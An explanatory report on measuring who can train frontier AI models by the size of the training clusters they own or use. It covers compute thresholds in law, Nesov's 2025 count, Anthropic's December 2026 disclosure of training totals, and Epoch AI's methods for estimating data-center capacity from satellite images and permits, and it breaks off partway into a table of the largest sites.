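# Ownership of the largest AI training clusters as a measure of who can reach the frontier

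## What a count of training clusters is meant to measure

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Few organizations can make one. A model-based count identifies them by the frontier models they have released, while a capacity-based count includes any organization that controls enough computing power to train one, whether or not it has released anything. A capacity-based count is possible because frontier training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, housed in buildings that cost billions of dollars and are visible in satellite images.

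### Training runs, chips and clusters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, software repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. All of this is arithmetic, so developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the chips.

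*What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much AI computing exists and who uses it, illustrates how large the totals are. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro, which manages around 38 trillion operations per second, would need some 400,000 years to do the same amount of computation. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip (a processor built for this kind of work), would need about 8,000 years running at its peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If 100,000 H100s shared the work, each achieving 40% of its peak, they would need about ten weeks.

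A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and the chips have to combine their results before each adjustment to the model, so slow connections leave them idle. Engineers therefore pack the chips tightly (one standard Nvidia rack holds 72) and join the racks with fast networks. Not every large group of chips qualifies as a training cluster. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* points out that some owners build large groups without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs.

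A site is a single data center campus, which is a looser unit than a cluster. Epoch AI's *Data centers* treats buildings as one site if they are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may not share a network, so one site can hold one or more clusters, and a ranking of sites only approximates a ranking of clusters.

Chips also differ in speed, which makes raw chip counts misleading. The usual remedy is to convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only peak speed, so two fleets with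 the same H100e can differ a good deal in memory, networking and the speed they reach in a real training run.

The last two terms are owner and user. In its site records, Epoch AI defines the owner as whoever owns the AI hardware, even if another company owns or runs the building, and the users as the AI developers whose work runs on that hardware. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, the data center company Crusoe is developing the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Anyone counting clusters has to decide which of the three to credit with the roughly one million H100e there. If the question is who can train a frontier model, the answer is mostly OpenAI.

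### Why hardware might decide who can enter

The argument for counting clusters is roughly that frontier training needs a very large cluster, the hardware is scarce and expensive, and one takes a year or more to finance and build. On this view, an organization that already has such a cluster can attempt frontier training, and one that doesn't must build or rent one first.

The scarcity of computing hardware is the best-supported step in the argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, and three firms share the market for the fast memory that sits beside the processor, so a newcomer has few other suppliers to turn to. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that the advantage accumulates, because companies with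 plenty of computing make better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more hardware.

The claim about time holds for the largest sites but is weaker for smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the largest sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, roughly what a million US homes use, though some of those dates are projections. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster, a smaller site in Memphis, in 122 days, after being told it would take two years.

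Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that reaches the computing equipment), including $26 billion for servers and networking. That looks like a formidable barrier, but Campbell Hutcheson, in an August 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, argues from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Anthropic already has customers whose demand is growing fast, so its case is weak evidence about what a newcomer could raise.

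The first premise needs the most care. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that larger initial training runs continue to improve models, even as a growing share of progress comes from techniques applied afterwards. That doesn't mean a developer needs the largest cluster in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2019 and 2025 the fastest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times faster than the largest known final training runs required, leaving experiments aside. A developer with a much smaller system could therefore have carried out the same final run. The argument still holds, but it needs a minimum cluster size, set below the size of the largest cluster.

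Owning the hardware does not make a company a frontier developer, since a cloud company can own an enormous fleet and rent it out. Capacity shows which companies could develop frontier models, but analysts also have to judge which ones are trying to.

### Advantages over counting released models

Data centers under construction are evidence of computing that somebody will have later, whereas a released model is evidence of computing that its developer had months earlier. Epoch AI includes planned sites in its data center database if work on the ground has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so in practice the database covers the next two to three years.

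A count based on capacity can also include organizations with no product on the market. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing a notable model or research paper. A count based on models would leave SSI out. NVIDIA (2026) announced that month that SSI would increase its computing by an order of magnitude, though a count of capacity would also need the starting figure. NVIDIA has also announced that Thinking Machines Lab, another young AI company, will deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's next-generation systems, partly to train frontier models.

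Companies can announce capacity more easily than they can acquire chips. In November 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) noted that two little-known companies, Luma and Poolside, were each planning 2 GW of capacity, and interpreted Luma's plan as partly a symptom of a frothy market. Luma's site, a joint project with the Saudi-backed company Humain, would not be complete until 2028 or 2029. Plans can also shrink, as when Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Counting clusters only after construction has started gives less early warning but makes the count much less noisy.

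### Nesov's count of June 2025

In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) counted the companies that had access to frontier training compute and were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Five companies met both conditions: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Because the first condition was access, companies that rent their chips could qualify.

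The amount of compute that counted as frontier rose every year. The H100e (H100-equivalent) column below uses his own conversion, which counts each chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation as 2.5 H100s.

| Year | Frontier training system | H100e | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks | 250,000 | $7–11 billion |
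| 2026 | 400,000 Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks, on a 1 GW campus | 1,000,000 | $35–45 billion |

The 2026 row comes from one site, Stargate Abilene, which Vladimir_Nesov took as the lower bound for that year. A company that extended its 2025 system could reach that level for another $30–35 billion. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* puts Abilene's cost at some $27 billion for about 5,600 racks and their networking, plus $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. The H100 systems of 2024 could still go into older air-cooled halls, but the 2026 systems need liquid cooling and a gigawatt of power, so they need newly built sites. In late 2026 Epoch AI estimated Abilene at 1.02 million H100e, very near his figure, and at about $31 billion, somewhat below his range for the site's full cost.

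His evidence for the five names was uneven. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene, with 100,000 chips that were either running or about to be. Anthropic had Amazon's Project Rainier, with 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. For xAI he relied on a podcast in which Musk spoke of 30,000 "GB200s" already in place and 110,000 to come, but that product name is ambiguous, and the second number might mean 55,000 chips. He included Meta because it could afford a system of the right size and seemed willing to buy one. A stricter count would have left Meta out until the chips were in place.

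Nesov also tried a stricter test, based on how many chips are tightly linked together. Developers now train models to reason by having them generate long answers and rewarding the good ones. Generation is much slower if the model doesn't fit in one group of chips linked tightly enough to work as a single large chip. H100s come in groups of eight, too few for many current frontier models. The newer racks link 72, and Google has long built its TPUs into very large groups. If a frontier cluster must consist of such large groups, only Google and OpenAI clearly had one in 2025. Nesov's count in the same post is therefore five or two, depending on the network he requires.

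For 2026 he forecast that Google and OpenAI would still qualify, and that Anthropic, Meta and xAI plausibly would. He reasoned mostly from lead times. The buildings and power for a gigawatt site take at least nine months, and installing the chips takes two or three more, so anyone who wanted a 2026 system had to be building or close to it. He could not tell whether Amazon was doing so for Anthropic. xAI still had to raise the $30–35 billion within 2025. Amazon and Meta might be able to link several campuses instead, with enough bandwidth to train as one system.

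He knew of no contender beyond these five, and he gave a Chinese company only a tiny chance, in case Huawei suddenly solved its chip supply problem. He also called the compute barrier increasingly insurmountable for any company that had not already done impressive AI work. Epoch AI names the same five developers (xAI now goes by SpaceXAI) as having the most computing power in 2025–2026.

### The data behind such counts

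Nesov pieced his figures together from company statements, press reports and arithmetic. Systematic public data became available only shortly before his post. In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of 500 "AI supercomputers" that had started operating since 2019. To be included, a system had to be on one contiguous campus, use chips suited to AI training, and start with at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at that time, so the threshold rose as the leading systems got faster.

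The main finding on ownership was that companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. By March 2025 the fastest public system, El Capitan at the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the speed of xAI's Colossus. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the computing that met its definition, but it probably understates companies' share, because governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do.

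The gaps in the dataset make it unusable for a count by individual organization. It covered about half of Meta's computing, none of Apple's and, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), under 4% of Google's TPUs. A ranking of companies from these records would have placed Google far too low, and Pilz and colleagues declined to publish one. Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" and has since retired it in favour of a newer database.

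That successor, which Epoch AI launched in November 2025, counts sites. It began with 13 large US data centers, whose size Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. By early December 2026 it covered 96 sites. Epoch AI estimates that these accounted for 46% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The records include a chip owner for 86 of the sites and a user for only 71.

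Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) switched from counting by site to counting by company. It estimates how many AI chips each large owner holds, wherever they are, and attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five US "hyperscalers" (companies with very large numbers of data centers). The database groups all Chinese owners into one entry, so it can't show how many Chinese companies hold enough chips for a frontier training run. It also doesn't show how many of Google's chips are available to Google DeepMind, because, according to Epoch AI, Google splits them between that lab, its other products and its cloud customers.

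Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents the newest of the databases, which estimates how much computing each of the five leading US developers uses, whether rented or owned. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, at more than a million H100e each for December 2025. Those totals combine research, training and inference (running finished models) across many locations, so a developer with a million H100e may have no single cluster anywhere near that size.

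## Setting the compute requirement for a frontier model

The compute requirement is the minimum amount of computing an organization must have to be counted as able to train a frontier model. It determines, for example, whether a newcomer with one cluster of 50,000 H100s qualifies. Reasonable choices in late 2026 differ by a factor of ten or more, so the choice can affect the count more than errors in measuring the clusters do.

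### From a training run to a number of chips

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

> training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves during the training run. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for other chips or for repairs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. At its full speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, an A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40% utilization, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19.

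Now take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and works at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds:

> 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,000 chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, needs about 160,000.

Both answers depend on the length of the run and on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The peak of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 works about twice as fast but somewhat less precisely. The table shows how many H100s each combination needs at 40% utilization.

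| Run length | 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 48,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The earlier estimate that 100,000 H100s could train Grok 4 in about ten weeks used the chips' 8-bit speed. The same run would take about 21 weeks at their 16-bit speed.

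The format matters even more on newer hardware. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with twice as fast for older chips. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, so a Rubin cluster of 100,000 H100e would do 16-bit training only about as fast as 45,000 H100s.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

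Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so outsiders have had to estimate them. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models took much less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also said the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

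Such a model needs fewer than 32,000 H100s for 90 days, according to the formula. The 100,000-chip systems that Nesov treated as the frontier of 2024 could train it in about a month.

"Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest models are among them. In a reply in backslashN's discussion, he wrote that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. The models below that threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

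He also cut his own estimate for the Opus 4 series. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, about what 50,000 H100s can do in one run. He now guesses about 25,000 H100s, working in 16-bit. For 90 days at 40% utilization, the formula gives totals close to his: 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the old guess and 7.8 × 10^25 for the new one. His hardware estimate fell by about half, but his FLOP estimate fell by about a factor of four because each chip also does half as many FLOP in 16-bit as in 8-bit. The hardware estimate is the relevant one for counting clusters.

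The new guess also had to fit Anthropic's prices. A model that takes a quarter of the training compute would normally have about half as many parameters, which would make it cheaper to run than Nesov had inferred from Anthropic's profit margins. He reconciled the two by assuming that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently when serving customers, and that it trained the model on less text per parameter. None of this is directly observable, so 25,000 is still a rough figure.

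A newcomer who rented 32,000 H100s for three months would probably not get a comparable model. The low totals depend on Anthropic's own methods, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved Opus 4.8 partly by training it on the output of the larger Mythos 5. If so, an outsider would also need a substitute for Mythos 5.

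Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, explains that developers need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So 10^26 FLOP may be enough for a frontier run once a developer knows how to do it, but working that out takes a good deal more compute.

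### Why the requirement moves

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute, through better model designs, data and training procedures. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency. Measuring it requires a scale that covers both old and new models, which most benchmarks don't provide because models reach the maximum score within a few years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

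> score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. By relating capability on this scale to training compute, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

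At that rate, a capability that took 160,000 H100s for 90 days would take about 27,000 a year later and about 4,500 the year after that. The think tank CNAS had earlier forecast a slower decline, with the cost of a given capability falling about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, even with cheaper hardware included.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved each year by about the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Some of that gain came from larger training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If everyone has the same methods, a better algorithm helps the leader and the newcomer alike, so the cluster size needed to keep up depends only on how fast the leaders' runs grow. With fourfold growth, a cluster that was just large enough one year would be a quarter of the necessary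 size the next.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the leaders' runs no longer have to grow that fast. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The number of chips required would then stop rising, at least for a developer with methods as good as Anthropic's.

Sixfold is also an average, and a small cluster may gain less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested them in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. The experiment left out reinforcement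 learning and anything companies had kept secret, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

Their small runs may be another reason for the low figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, one change to a model's design saves about 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A newcomer who copied the design on a small cluster would get little of the benefit.

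Recent progress may be faster than any of these averages. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found, in data OpenAI published in November 2026, that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs and better methods both reduce loss, so the acceleration alone doesn't show how much computing a newcomer could save. Measured capabilities also didn't start improving faster to the same degree, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

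Reinforcement learning is a further complication because it can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving these later stages out of the total because they usually took around 1% of the computing used for pretraining. That advice is now out of date, and a requirement for 2026 should cover all of training, as McCandlish's figures do.

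### Four ways to set it

**A fixed FLOP total** is the simplest choice and the one most laws use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, according to the National Law Review, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler defend such totals as a first filter because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also covers developers who have begun training and intend to pass the threshold. This makes it somewhat closer to a measure of capacity, but it would still exclude a company with an idle cluster.

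A fixed compute total goes out of date in two ways. It covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed total can also miss models at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could let developers train more capable models below 10^26, and a year later Anthropic confirmed that this had happened. McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had left outside regulation an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, and SB 53 requires California to review the law's definitions every year.

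**A fraction of the largest site.** A requirement of, say, one tenth of the largest site would need no such revision. A tenth would roughly match the gap that Pilz and colleagues found between the fastest company-owned systems and the largest known training runs. The requirement would rise quickly, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Companies also build large sites to serve customers, so one company's expansion could remove a competitor from the count even if nobody's training runs had grown and the competitor had kept all its chips.

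A lead at the frontier may last only months, so it might matter most who can train the next generation of models, which would set the requirement at the size of the next planned run. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or about 480,000 H100s for 90 days. This requirement is hard to estimate because outsiders rarely know the plans. Nesov had previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, which would take about twice as many chips. Plans can also change for reasons unrelated to hardware. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay the run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

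Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, came closest to putting a count of clusters into law. Besides its reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Heim and Koessler point out that this requirement applied to mere possession of the hardware, which an owner can also use to run finished models.

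The order didn't specify a number format for measuring a cluster's speed, so reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer willing to take 90 days could use a cluster a third as fast, and so could exceed the order's threshold for models on a cluster too small to report.

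In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to report regularly. The department kept the speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second, raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

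California nearly adopted the same speed. The bill *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the operator of such a cluster to assess whether a prospective customer meant to use it for a model large enough to fall under the law. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, places no such duty on cluster operators.

A speed trigger makes counting easier because an owner can work out a cluster's speed from a purchase order, long before any training run. But a fixed speed goes out of date just as a fixed total does. Stargate Abilene, at about a million H100e, is already at about 20 times the threshold.

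The table converts the candidates to H100s. The FLOP totals assume 90 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit numbers.

| Requirement | H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second in one data center | 50,000–100,000 |
| One tenth of a site the size of Stargate Abilene | 100,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's guess at Anthropic's next large run) | 480,000 |

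No single row is right for every purpose, so a count made in late 2026 could sensibly use two requirements. The lower would be 10^26 FLOP. At least one developer has advanced the frontier with less, but most others probably lack its methods. The upper would be the compute for the next planned run, which is closer to what the leaders seem to think they need. An organization that meets only the lower requirement might reach the frontier if it has or can acquire very efficient methods. One that meets both has enough hardware that the main remaining question is whether its methods are good enough.

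### What a lower requirement means for monitoring agreements

Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on the idea that dangerous models need large clusters, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could then watch the large clusters and ignore the rest. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that idea. backslashN called it really bad news for most such proposals and cited Plan A, which would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had modeled, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

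A covert project has no product launch to meet, so it can train for longer than a company would. In a year, about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilization can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. An agreement that used the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second would not cover that cluster, or several more like it. If efficiency improved sixfold over the following year, the same capability would then take about 1,300 chips. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the cluster size they monitored and would have far more sites to visit.

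Nesov is less pessimistic because he focuses on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require, which may still be a lot. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. If many improvements work best in large runs, as Davidson argues, a small covert cluster would also gain less from new methods than the sixfold average implies.

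His reply is reassuring only for now, because the 10^26 figure will fall too if algorithms keep improving. Plan A's publication rule would make this problem worse. Today an outsider who wants to train as efficiently as Anthropic has to rediscover its methods through experiments, which take a lot of computing that inspectors might notice. If developers had to publish those methods, a covert project could skip most of the experiments and would need little more than the chips for the final run.

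## Finding the clusters and estimating their size

A frontier model requires from about 32,000 to about 480,000 H100s. To find out who has that many, an analyst has to know how many chips each large site holds, which owners seldom publish. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate this from evidence that outsiders can buy or look up. The researchers find a site, estimate its electrical power, convert that power into a number of chips, and date the opening of each building.

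### Finding a site

Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. For example, Epoch's researchers learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

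In overhead images, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse, but it can be recognized by its rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits provide much of the information missing from the images. In the US, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its generators, and the application often gives the address, the facility's owner and the number of buildings planned.

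The database excludes most small sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold as roughly 100 MW of IT power at completion, and lower outside the US.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates the size of the computing load. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

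> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. When they have no better evidence, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

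One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out to about 212 MW.

The researchers know the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where they could compare the model with another estimate, such as one from a chip count, its result was 77% to 118% of that value. However, they tuned the model on the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

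The model gives badly wrong estimates if someone misidentifies the equipment. The researchers first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so the estimate for its New Carlisle site in Indiana relies instead on satellite images of the buildings, regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and outside reporting.

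Other sources help to catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene, six sources put the total power of one building at between 139 and 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. The eight buildings therefore have 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of total power. Announcements often give a figure without specifying which of the two it is. The 1,246 MW that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, is IT power alone, so the comparable figure for Abilene is 824 MW, not 1.2 GW. By IT power, Colossus 2 is about 50% larger than Abilene.

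### From power to H100-equivalents

The next step needs the type of chip:

> chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
>
> H100e = chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14 for all chips, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The final divisor is the H100's 8-bit speed. Nvidia's data sheets normally list twice the usable speed because Nvidia assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic but is mostly not used in frontier training runs. Forgetting to halve a new chip's listed speed doubles the site's estimated size.

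For example, Epoch AI lists 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips in one pair of buildings at Abilene, on 206 MW of IT power, or about 2 kW per chip with all overheads included. Each chip has a peak of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, equal to 2.5 H100s, so the pair comes to about 255,000 H100e. Both the chip type and the number of chips are estimates. The buildings have slightly larger chillers than the earlier ones, which suggests they hold the same number of servers, each using a little more power. Nvidia was also selling more B300s by then.

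More often, the researchers infer the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two generations of TPU. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, they assume Nvidia B200s.

A company's own figures replace these inferences wherever they exist, and each chip record labels separately whether the chip type and the chip count came from a company or from an estimate. Among the large sites, Colossus 2 has the best disclosure. SpaceX's S-1, which it filed before selling shares to the public, described a first group of about 110,000 GB200 processors using 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* multiplied the 210 MW by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power, and converted the chips to 278,000 H100e. The filing also described 110,000 GB300s and a further expansion of at least 220,000 chips. Epoch dates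 the point when all of these were running to mid-June 2026, with the site at 440,000 chips, 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e.

Nesov was unsure of xAI's numbers in 2025 because the product name "GB200" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means a package containing two B200 chips, but Epoch's researchers find that people in the industry usually use it for a single chip. The power figure in the filing supports the single-chip reading. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives 1.9 kW, about what a server at Abilene uses per chip.

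Disclosure at the other large sites is less complete. The chip type at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is public, but the figure for its total computing capacity still depends on an estimate of its electrical power. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, that number was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch already counted as open.

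### Dating each building

Large sites open one building at a time, so an estimate of a site's current computing capacity depends on which buildings are operating. Satellite images show when workers clear the land, finish the roofs and install the generators. In September 2025 they also showed cars parked in neat rows outside Abilene's first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only the first building as operational at that date.

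When a building looks finished from outside, the researchers often estimate when it will start operating from how long earlier buildings took. At New Carlisle they use a rule of thumb of five months from a completed roof to operation, and add time if equipment is still missing.

Heat is better evidence than appearance that a data hall is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* draws on infrared drone video, taken on August 31, 2026, of a row of six large tents that Meta uses as data halls. Only four of the tents had bright roof vents. At the power plant next door, about 69% of the turbine capacity was running, close to the two thirds that four tents out of six would need. The researchers counted four tents as running.

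Epoch AI expects its estimated opening dates to be within three months of the actual date 80% of the time for sites large enough to set a record, and within six months for other sites. The record size doubles about every seven months, so a three-month error in the date matters roughly as much as a 35% error in size.

### The five largest sites in November 2026

Epoch AI gave these figures on November 30, 2026. The last column divides computing by power.

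| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
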